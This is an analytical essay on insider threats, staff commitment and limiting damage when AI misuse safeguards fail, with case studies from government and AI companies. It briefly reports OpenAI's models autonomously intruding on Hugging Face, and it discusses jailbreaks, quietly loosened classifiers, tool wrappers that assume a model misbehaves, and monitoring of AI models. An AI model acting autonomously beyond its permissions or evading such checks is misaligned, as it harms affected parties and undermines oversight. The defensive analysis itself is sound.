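Researchers can learn more from interviews than from questionnaires about why people keep quiet. Rice and Searle studied a high-security organisation that is part of Britain's critical national infrastructure and was going through considerable change. According to CREST, the security-threat research centre that funded the work, they interviewed managers and staff about the changes. They then investigated three insider cases in two departments, using further interviews and personnel and security files, and ran an anonymous survey of both departments.

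One case study, based on 16 interviews, involved a longstanding employee who opened secret documents without any work reason. The employee opened an average of 371 files a month for seven months and shared some of them with teammates. The employee had received earlier warnings for similar hoarding. The investigators found curiosity and a wish to see the "bigger picture", but no malicious purpose. The employee received a final written warning and became subject to random checks.

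The team had known about it for a long time. The documents helped people with their work and their promotion applications, and colleagues often joked about the teammate who knew everything. One manager said afterwards that this person had been the most likely member of the team to become an insider threat.

Some of the organisation's security measures had discouraged people from speaking up. Everyone needed a security clearance to keep their job, and staff worried that reporting a concern might backfire. The personnel department had a reputation for starting disciplinary proceedings too readily, and one employee remembered a whistleblower who had been "hounded out". Because everyone had passed the vetting, colleagues assumed that they could trust one another, and they had learned from the "need to know" rule not to ask about other people's work.

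This is good evidence of how silence disables a defence, but it doesn't fit the idea that disloyalty causes the silence. The team was loyal to its own member, and the employee was trying to be useful to the team. Strong attachment to an employer can also keep people silent. An engineer who is proud of the company, and who would score very well on a commitment questionnaire, may keep quiet about a breach to protect the company's reputation.

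The case is limited as evidence because the organisation's security leaders helped choose the incidents and arranged access to the interviewees, so the researchers might never have seen a case that embarrassed those leaders. The interviewees were also explaining their conduct after an official investigation had condemned it. The wider project found four kinds of offender, which Coventry University's *Four types of employees who are potential insider threats* calls omitters, slippers, retaliators and serial transgressors. Only the name "retaliators" suggests the vengeful employee people commonly imagine.

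### Do policies fail without sincere commitment?

Lang (2022), the director of the Pentagon's Personnel and Security Research Center, makes the boldest claim for commitment. In *Seven (Science-Based) Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, he argues that even limited policies will succeed if enough people have the knowledge, skill and personal commitment to protect an organisation. He adds that "without individuals' sincere commitments, the most extensive insider threat policies will fail."

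Lang has evidence that formal controls miss a lot. Of more than 200 Americans convicted of spying since the Second World War, all but one seem to have joined the government with no intention of spying. Screening at recruitment could not have caught them, because their debts, grievances or divided loyalties came later. People with top-secret clearances faced a new investigation every five years, and some spies saw the interval as an opportunity. In a related study of people who removed sensitive material, 73% used no technology. They typically carried papers out in a bag or under their clothes, and eleven people memorised what they wanted. In most insider incidents, someone had noticed worrying behaviour and either failed to report it or reported it to somebody who mishandled it.

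All of this evidence comes from cases where the controls failed. A clerk who would have sold secrets but could never open the files does not appear in a study of convicted spies. Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer, since many people with debts or grievances never betray anyone.

Technical limits on access also work on people who have no commitment. The account controls that slowed SILENTSHIELD's red team would have hindered a disloyal employee too. In the hoarding case, the computers evidently did not fully enforce the "need to know" rule, and tighter permissions could have kept most of those files closed to the employee.

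The claim that committed staff can make limited policies succeed is even weaker, because most attackers are outsiders. Commitment is also not enough to keep servers patched. In 2025, defenders worked harder but still fell behind on patching.

A weaker version of Lang's claim still holds, because someone has to set permissions, remove old accounts and keep important alerts switched on. At the infrastructure organisation that CISA tested, someone had switched one off. An organisation can probably tolerate indifference in most of its staff if the few people who maintain its controls are conscientious. Lang calls technical safeguards important and objects only to relying on them alone.

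### Defenders who attack or leave

Skilled defenders can do unusual harm if they change sides. In December 2025, an incident-response manager and a ransomware negotiator pleaded guilty in Florida to an extortion conspiracy. The US Justice Department said they and a third man, who also worked in cybersecurity, had used the ALPHV BlackCat ransomware against several American victims in 2023. They had agreed to give the gang behind the software 20% of the ransoms, and extracted about $1.2 million from one victim.

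The case is better evidence that security work teaches skills criminals value than that security depends on loyalty. The victims were other companies, so a breach count would list these men as outsiders. They misused their expertise, which no employer can take back by closing an account. One of them told the FBI that he had wanted to get out of debt, a motive he could have had even if he was fond of his employer.

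CISA, whose red team carried out SILENTSHIELD, shrank from about 3,400 staff at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 by the end of the year, after the Trump administration cut jobs and encouraged people to resign. CISA also ended contracts that supported its red-team work, though it said that its red team was still operating. With nearly a third fewer people, it can presumably do less to warn and test other agencies, but nobody has published a measurement of the effect on security.

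The run of breaches at federal agencies in autumn 2026 followed these cuts, but that does not show that the cuts caused them. The Pentagon defends its own networks, an outside vendor ran the platform behind the FBI's jobs website, and attackers had better AI tools than before. It would be odd to call the cuts themselves a loss of staff commitment, since the employer ended many of these jobs, but they may have damaged the commitment of those who stayed. Moore and colleagues cite research in which employees who believed their employer had broken an unwritten bargain were more likely to behave badly, but no public study has tested this at CISA.

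Even ordinary turnover weakens a defence team. If a team of 20 analysts loses a quarter of them each year, and each replacement takes six months to become useful, it loses the equivalent of two and a half analysts, an eighth of its capacity, even if it fills every vacancy on the same day. An AI developer's misuse investigators would be just as hard to replace. The Pentagon's red teams have lost experts who had no objection to the work but left because of pay and travel.

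Burnout probably causes some departures and some of the carelessness. In a 2025 survey by ISC2, a professional association for security workers, nearly half said they were exhausted by trying to keep up with new threats and technologies. Lang links burnout to late patching, though only in passing. Neither source shows how many breaches exhaustion causes. Exhausted analysts may still be committed to their work, in which case fewer false alarms and another colleague on the night shift will help more than appeals to loyalty.

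### Surveillance, shared control and fair treatment

Employers most often respond to insider risk by monitoring staff, and narrow monitoring can work well. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of anyone with sensitive access who resigns or is dismissed, a check that has uncovered numerous breaches recorded in its data. The review is cheap, and it doesn't single anyone out because it applies to everyone who leaves such a post.

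Broad surveillance has greater drawbacks. Moore and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on restriction, monitoring and punishment can alienate employees and so increase the threat. In their later paper on all three of their cases, which CREST summarises, Searle and Rice similarly report that too much, too little or inconsistent control upset the balance of trust. Employees broke rules to protect their relationships, their professional goals or their wellbeing in a workplace they found unpredictable. Surveillance seems most likely to deepen a grievance when managers enforce the rules unevenly, or when employees could lose their jobs over something they disclose in good faith.

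Nobody has measured how large this effect is, and the Software Engineering Institute's simulation leaves it out. Its numbers do show how large the effect would have to be. If monitoring stopped half of all attacks but doubled the number of disgruntled employees, the organisation would suffer exactly as many successful attacks as before:

300 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 150 × 0.002

It would also have paid for the monitoring and would have twice as many unhappy staff. A doubling may be unlikely, but a smaller increase would still cancel part of the benefit.

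Two-person rules avoid much of this resentment because they apply to everybody, including the boss. Two authorised people must approve a dangerous action, such as copying an entire database or switching off an alarm. If one administrator in a thousand would agree to a theft, and the two decide independently, the chance that both would agree is one in a million. But friends and teammates do not decide independently, so in the hoarding case a second approver from the same team might well have approved the request without scrutiny. The second person should come from another group and understand what the request would do. The rule slows work down, so it suits a short list of dangerous actions, and it does not help when staff fail to install a patch.

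Fair treatment can address problems that locks and cameras can't, including carelessness, reluctance to speak up and resignations. It means predictable discipline, honest explanations of unwelcome changes and manageable workloads. The evidence that it prevents attacks comes from weak surveys, but it has other benefits, such as keeping experienced staff, so an employer risks little by trying it. CREST advises managers to find out the cause of an angry employee's grievance and to apologise if an apology is due, but also to accept that some people will be better off leaving.

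Treating staff well will not stop every insider. One of Verizon's contributors examined almost 270,000 work computers and found that about one employee in 500 had opened extremist, exploitative or similarly compromising material. A blackmailer could use that against someone who had no complaint about the employer. The North Korean workers who obtain remote jobs under false names were never committed to the employer in the first place. Organisations need access limits and identity checks to guard against such insiders.

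Safe channels for complaint most directly address the problem of staff staying silent. CREST warns that loyal employees who raise concerns about a change and feel ignored may stop reporting other people's misconduct too. An employer that ignores complaints about a reorganisation may therefore hear about fewer security problems. Catrantzos, writing for security practitioners, likewise wants staff to have a meaningful part in protection rather than only being watched.

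People have good reasons to avoid a reporting channel, so its design matters. Lang lists loyalty to colleagues, fear of retaliation and reluctance to get somebody fired. If every report starts a disciplinary case, someone who only suspects that a colleague is in trouble will probably keep quiet. With a better channel, the organisation could start with a conversation or practical help when the evidence is slight, and would tell the person who made the report what happened next. Staff also need a route to someone outside the organisation, such as a regulator, because managers who want to hide a fault are unlikely to act on a report about it.

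## Staff commitment inside AI companies

At an AI company, controlling misuse depends mainly on the people who test the models, tune the classifiers, investigate suspicious accounts, look after the weights (the parameters that make up a model) and decide when to release it. Any of them could reveal secrets after turning against the company. If they stop caring, or leave and nobody replaces them, important work may not get done:

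| Job | What a hostile employee could reveal | What might go undone |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Jailbreaks that still work | Retests after a repair |
| Tuning classifiers | Which harmful requests get through | Updates when a new jailbreak appears |
| Investigating accounts | How the company recognises a banned customer who returns | Searches for projects split across accounts |
| Looking after the weights | The model itself | Withdrawing access from people who have changed jobs |
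| Deciding on releases | Known weaknesses of coming models | Delaying a model that fails its tests |

Stolen weights would be the hardest loss to repair, because the thief could misuse the model as freely as an open-weight one. A leaked jailbreak is less serious because the company can train a classifier against it, but a tester who leaves still knows how to find new ones.

Neglect and quiet sabotage may be harder to notice than theft. In the earlier example, a model has ten seriously harmful conversations a day and a classifier catches 95% of them. If an engineer loosened the classifier so that it caught only 80%, average misses would rise from one every two days to two a day. Nobody would see the extra misses, and honest customers would probably get fewer refusals, so the change could look like an improvement.

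A company can guard against an employee deliberately loosening its misuse classifier by having a separate team send known harmful requests through the live system. Out of 200 such requests, the original classifier would catch about 190 and the loosened one about 160, a difference far too large to be chance. This check also catches honest mistakes, and managers do not have to judge anyone's loyalty.

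### Thefts and alleged spying

The best-known prosecutions of AI company staff concern trade secrets rather than safeguards. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the chips, software and networking equipment in the data centres where Google trains large AI models. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

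A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, although the judge found the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing. The State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

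Ding was an unsophisticated thief, but he copied files from Google for almost a year using Google's own cloud service. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of anyone who resigns, but that check would have come more than six months after his last upload. Ding had worked at Google for three years before the thefts began, and prosecutors said a Chinese company was trying to recruit him at the time. His motive seems to have been ambition rather than a grievance. The stolen files could help a competitor build a data centre, but they would not directly help anyone misuse a Google model.

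A newer case at OpenAI has not come to trial. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Cameras had filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer, near the room on several dates, though he was not authorized to attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that he had booked a flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October.

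Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications. Prosecutors had not alleged in mid-October that a foreign government directed him, but they now say he was affiliated with the Saudi government, uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). According to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's, prosecutors said that a member of the Saudi military had booked a flight out of the country for Alfozan's wife and baby. Alfozan's lawyer replied that the man was the wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem. Alfozan was free on bond by 25 November (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

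According to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026), OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. It said this before the allegations about Dropbox and photographs became public. OpenAI found the recorder quickly and says its own models helped trace it to Alfozan. But limits on file access would not have stopped the recorder from capturing what executives said.

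Employees can also evade software that monitors large file transfers by photographing a screen. In February 2026 US prosecutors charged two former Google engineers and one engineer's husband with stealing trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that Google's secrets concerned a processor for its Pixel phones, so the case is not about the theft of AI models. The US Department of Justice alleges that the defendants had about 24 photographs of a work computer's screen showing another company's secrets.

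Some departing staff go to a competitor. In a 2025 lawsuit, xAI said a researcher had admitted in writing that he stole secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to take to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claim that he resigned three days after selling about $7 million of its shares. Shares that employees cannot yet sell make leaving expensive, but employees have less financial reason to stay once they can sell them.

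xAI also sued OpenAI, but the court dismissed that suit. In Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm explains that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI ever received or used the stolen material. Even if it had, xAI would have struggled to prove that a particular file influenced a finished model. Leaks about safeguards would be similarly hard to trace, because a jailbreak rarely shows whether its user invented it or learned it from a former employee.

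### When safety staff oppose their employer

On the day it dismissed Alfozan, OpenAI publicly defended dismissing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information, but they say they lost their jobs for putting safety first.

Most employers can assume that a committed security specialist is on their side, because an intruder who robs a bank's customers usually hurts the bank too. At an AI company, much of the harm from misuse falls on outsiders, while stricter safeguards may reduce sales or delay a release. Commitment to the work may therefore lead someone who joined to protect the public to oppose the employer.

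Organisational commitment is a poor measure of how well an AI company's staff will prevent misuse. A tester who objects to a release might score low on a questionnaire about attachment to the employer, yet search harder for jailbreaks than anyone else. A devoted colleague might approve a weak safeguard to help the company beat a competitor. Ordinary security staff face similar conflicts when managers want to hide a breach, but at an AI company they can arise with every release.

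Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides of the October dispute. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate July's intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve people's ability to monitor AI models. According to the researchers' joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all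 three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a genuine confidentiality rule to make a model safer. OpenAI has not said publicly which information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the breach was. It would help to know what METR was entitled to see and whether OpenAI has dismissed people for similar breaches that involved no safety dispute.

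The three researchers also fear that what OpenAI has said about their dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. This is plausible because staff in Rice and Searle's study were afraid to report concerns. But the researchers' letter does not measure how OpenAI's remaining staff reacted. Even a fall in internal complaints could mean either that staff were afraid to complain or that they had less to complain about.

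The dispute began with an incident in which models acted on their own, so it is not directly about misuse. But an employee who thinks a biological-weapons filter is too weak has to raise that concern with the same company, under the same confidentiality rules.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI. Both resigned in May 2024, and the company disbanded their team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month OpenAI dropped exit terms under which former employees who criticised it could have lost shares they had already earned. Those terms had given people who knew about safety problems a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

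### Fewer secrets shared, fewer warnings

AI companies have good reasons to restrict access to their model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, describes 38 ways to attack or steal weights. It recommends keeping them on a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them and setting up programmes against insider threats.

The risk of theft grows with the number of people who have access to the weights. Suppose each person independently has a 0.1% chance of stealing them in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is then 39% with 500 people and 5% with 50.

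If the company applies the same restriction to evidence about its safeguards, serious faults are more likely to go unreported. Suppose only those 50 people can read the test results, and each has a 2% chance of noticing and reporting a serious fault. The chance that anyone reports it is then 64%, compared with almost 100% if 500 people can read them. If a colleague's dismissal frightens the 50 and cuts each person's chance to 0.5%, the chance of any report falls to 22%.

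These percentages are invented, but they suggest a way to ease the dilemma. Employees can see that a classifier failed a test without having a copy of the weights, so a company can guard the weights closely while showing test results to many more employees.

Working jailbreaks are harder to handle because the text that proves a fault can also be used to misuse the model. The full text could go to a few people who can reproduce the problem, while other staff see how often the jailbreak works and what kind of harm it allows. At least one recipient should be outside the company, as the regulator is in British bank tests.

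### Legal protection for warnings

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers of the most advanced AI models from forbidding or punishing certain reports by employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and gives expert-level help with a biological weapon as one example.

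Employees can take these reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month, and pass reports to directors and senior officers at least once a quarter. These rules partly meet the need for feedback and for a way to bypass an immediate manager.

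The act leaves gaps that matter for misuse. A classifier that lets through thousands of scam letters would rarely create a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. The act may not cover an engineer without safety duties who notices a dangerous fault, or a tester employed by an outside firm. It also does not list journalists or independent evaluators such as METR as recipients of reports, so an employee who warned only them would probably not be protected under the act. Other laws may still help, since California has long protected employees who report lawbreaking to the authorities.

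In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic said that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy, and that it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns includes an anonymous hotline. But anonymity is weak protection when few people have the information. If only three people knew about a failed test, managers could easily guess who reported it.

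### Measuring the effect on misuse

None of these cases shows that an employee's loss of commitment allowed a customer to misuse a model. Comparing companies would not settle whether this happens, because there are only a few leading developers and they differ in their models, their customers and how hard they look for misuse. Departures are also hard to interpret. Losing staff may weaken safeguards, but staff may also leave because managers have already weakened them.

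A company could learn more by comparing how many planted harmful requests its classifiers catch, and how quickly its staff repair a new jailbreak, before and after a team loses several members. Planted requests are useful because the company knows how many there are, whereas it never knows how many real misusers it has missed. To separate the effects of lost commitment from those of lost capacity, it would also have to compare teams whose members resigned in protest with teams whose members left for ordinary reasons, such as moving to another city.

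## Limiting the damage when a safeguard fails

Some attacks will succeed even when the staff are loyal and the filters are good. Security engineers plan for this with a rule called "assume breach", which means that the owner of a system limits the damage in advance. Zero trust designs, which American agencies have been slow to finish, are one way to apply the rule. AI developers can follow it too, but much of the harm from misuse happens in places they do not control, such as bank accounts, laboratories and other people's networks.

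### Containing an intruder

Under *least privilege*, each person and program has only the access that their work requires. If a bookkeeper can open invoices but not personnel files, a thief with the bookkeeper's password cannot open those files either. *Segmentation* divides a network into parts and guards the connections between them. An intruder on one machine in an undivided network of 1,000 can try to reach the other 999. If the owner splits the network into 20 segments of 50, the intruder can directly reach only 49 others. The split achieves little, though, if one administrator's password works in all 20 segments.

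Backups let an organisation restore files that an attacker has destroyed or locked. Attackers often target the backups first, so at least one copy should be offline or in storage that nobody can alter. Backups cannot undo a theft. Rebuilding every server in the Pentagon's personnel data centre would not take the records back from whoever copied them.

Staff respond better to an attack if they have rehearsed. They need to know who is allowed to disconnect a server on a Sunday night, how to reach one another when email is down, and whether the backups can be restored. Reporting the incident mostly helps other organisations, which the same attackers may target next.

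### How much the controls help

The best-measured control is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023) examined business accounts on Microsoft's login service that had shown suspicious activity. They estimated that multi-factor authentication cut the risk of compromise by 99.2%, and by 98.6% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. The researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the service, and they did not randomly assign which accounts used the protection. Companies that turn it on probably take other precautions too.

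A login code sent by text message works less well against attackers who target specific people. Thomas and Moscicki of Google reported in *New research: How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (2019) that these codes blocked all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. An average success rate for an AI safeguard could hide a similar difference between casual and determined misusers.

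The benefit of multi-factor authentication looks far smaller for whole organisations. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Organisations that used multi-factor authentication widely were only about 1.4 times less likely to have an incident. Those that hardened their systems, which means switching off functions and settings that attackers could exploit, were nearly six times less likely to have one.

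The two results are compatible. In the earlier example of 5,000 accounts, cutting the risk to each by 99% would leave about a 5% chance of losing at least one in a year. But attackers who cannot use a password can exploit an unpatched flaw or come in through a supplier. Some firms that tick the box on an insurer's form have probably also left a few old accounts unprotected.

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have five basic controls in place, including firewalls, timely software updates and limits on access. The government says that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer claims on cyber insurance. But firms that seek certification are likely to be careful in other ways too, so the controls probably account for only part of the difference.

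*The State of Ransomware 2024*, a survey by the security vendor Sophos, covered 2,974 organisations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Attackers tried to compromise the backups in 94% of them, and 57% of those attempts succeeded. The median recovery cost was $3 million where the backups were compromised and $375,000 where they were not. Attackers skilled enough to compromise backups may also do more damage elsewhere, so secure backups might not have saved the victims the whole difference.

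Nearly all this evidence comes from companies that sell security or insurance. Insurers lose money if they misjudge which controls prevent claims, so their private records are more trustworthy than most marketing. But they have less reason to publish results that would deter customers.

### Stronger models for fewer people

The AI counterpart of least privilege is to give each customer only the abilities their work requires. In a staged release, a developer first offers a model to a small group, fixes what goes wrong and then widens access.

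Anthropic initially limited access to Mythos because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). About 150 organisations received a preview in April, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, to everyone. Organisations that want the looser version now have to apply through one of Anthropic's two verification programmes, for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

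The American government treated the two versions differently too. Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that the commerce secretary cleared Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders in late June, while Fable 5 was still under export controls. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which is reasonable if the danger depends more on who uses a model than on what it will answer.

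In August 2026 OpenAI divided Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into Blue and Red tiers and added a model for authorised vulnerability research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. GPT-6 Astra followed in September and was the first model to reach "Critical", the highest level for hacking ability on OpenAI's own scale. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the released version to defensive uses and would open the advanced functions in stages through Daybreak.

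In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, at first for a small number of approved customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reported that the company feared the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if malicious users gained access to it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), from the software directory TrustList, adds that customers need Red access plus a further approval, and that OpenAI requires them to enforce multi-factor authentication.

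That last requirement matters because a thief can steal a verified customer's account. Suppose 1,000 approved organisations each give access to 50 people, and each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year. Thieves would then take an average of 50 accounts a year. If multi-factor authentication cut the risk by 99%, the average would fall to one every two years, which still leaves a 39% chance of losing at least one account each year. Developers therefore still have to monitor what verified customers' accounts do.

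Verified access also disadvantages those left out. Large companies with security departments can fill in the forms, but a school or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may never apply. If attackers get similar abilities from an open-weight model a few months later, only the best-defended organisations will have had a head start.

### Limits on tools

Developers can also limit what a model does with its answers. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that the model only produces a message naming a tool, and a separate program, the wrapper, reads the message and runs the tool. The wrapper can therefore block the tool call or require a person's approval first, even when a jailbreak has led the model to request it. For example, an agent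 cannot scan a bank's servers if its wrapper offers no way to contact outside computers.

Rescorla says that current best practice for agents is to assume the model will misbehave and to limit the damage. This works well for a company worried about its own agent, because the company controls the software around the model. It does much less against misuse. The Chinese espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 built its own software to direct Claude, and a developer can limit only the tools it hosts itself, not those in a program on somebody else's machine.

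### Anthropic's pause on releases

The most complete restriction is not to release a model at all. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

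Anthropic has separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Johnson's report conflates this delay with the release pause, but Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, distinguishes them. The six-week minimum applies to the training, and Amodei gave no date for the end of the release pause. Models already on sale stay available. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

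The pause is better evidence of commitment than a written policy, because it costs Anthropic sales. But Anthropic set the standard for the classifiers itself and will presumably judge when they meet it. Johnson reports that outside evaluators such as METR and SecureBio now have "employee-like access" to the company's models, so they might be able to check that judgment. Amodei wants legislation that requires testing and audits, which would make such checks depend less on one company's goodwill.

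Amodei writes that whether people can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well they are tested. But Rescorla thinks it is impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, who can turn to open-weight models. If he is right, a pause at one company only delays such misuse, and the value of the delay depends on what other people do in the meantime.

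### Defences outside the model

Some defences work whether the attacker used a jailbroken model, an open-weight model or no model at all. A fraudster has to get money out of somebody's account, and Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, notes that banks already use software that flags fraudulent payments within milliseconds. If a pensioner who has never sent anyone more than £200 tries to send £10,000 to a new account, the bank can flag the payment without knowing whether an AI model wrote the letter that deceived them.

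Companies that make DNA to order provide a similar checkpoint for biological weapons. Screening software compares each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones, and the company can halt production if the software finds a match. AI can weaken this defence by redesigning a protein so that its sequence no longer resembles those in the database. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested screening programs against redesigned versions of proteins of concern and found that some programs missed many of them. After their makers updated them, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

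The researchers ran this test on computers and did not make the proteins to see whether they were harmful. It is still a good example of the red-team cycle working outside an AI company, because the researchers, before publishing, told the people who could make repairs. Screening has a gap if some suppliers do not do it, because a misuser will order from them.

The main outside defence against hacking is better software. Defenders can patch faster, or they can prove that a program lacks certain flaws. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic, working with a company called Theorem, has now used Claude to write machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are shared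 components that programmers use to build larger programs. In some cases Claude found bugs and had to fix them first.

The starting point was fuzz testing, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes. Testing cannot cover every possible input, as a proof does. An input of only ten bytes has 256^10, or about 1.2 × 10^24, possible values, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 38 billion years.

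The proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) are limited to inputs under 64 megabytes at 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests feed in data. They show that the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They also assume a mathematical model of a computer running Linux on a RISC-V chip, while most office machines have other chips.

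A program can meet that standard and still be insecure, for example if its designers let any user print the password file. But memory errors are the most persistent category of flaw in Verizon's data, so removing them from widely shared components would prevent a good deal of ordinary hacking.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends first verifying small, widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and only with a definite plan for getting people to adopt the verified code. Larger programs need other measures. Adoption matters because a verified library doesn't protect people who keep running the old one, and organisations are slow to install even urgent patches. Rescorla thinks AI currently favours attackers in software security and may do so for some time.

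### Telling the authorities

When a safeguard fails badly, a warning can help governments and other developers contain the harm. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

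New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report such incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. European data protection law already gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, so the deadline is not extreme.

Neither deadline is short enough to stop an attack in progress. Anthropic needed ten days to trace the 2025 espionage campaign, and an intruder can give a ransomware gang access to a network in seconds. The reports are more useful for warning other developers and showing regulators which safeguards fail.

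SB 53 also defines a critical incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company could have its most dangerous model stolen and not have to report it until someone was hurt. Using AI to write scam letters would not count, even if it went on for a year.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, made a looser international promise when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Shared alerts could help against misusers who spread a project across several companies' models. However, the United States,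 China, Google and Meta did not sign, so if a misuser split the work between ChatGPT and Gemini, only OpenAI would have promised to share alerts.

### Ten successes in a thousand attempts

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to misuse a model and the defence stops 99% of them, so ten succeed. If each success costs somebody £10,000, the total is £100,000, which a bank or an insurer can absorb. If each kills 5,000 people, 50,000 die. Security teams tolerate regular breaches because most of them resemble the first case, and a critic can fairly object that a practice that accepts some failures is the wrong model for preventing misuse involving weapons.

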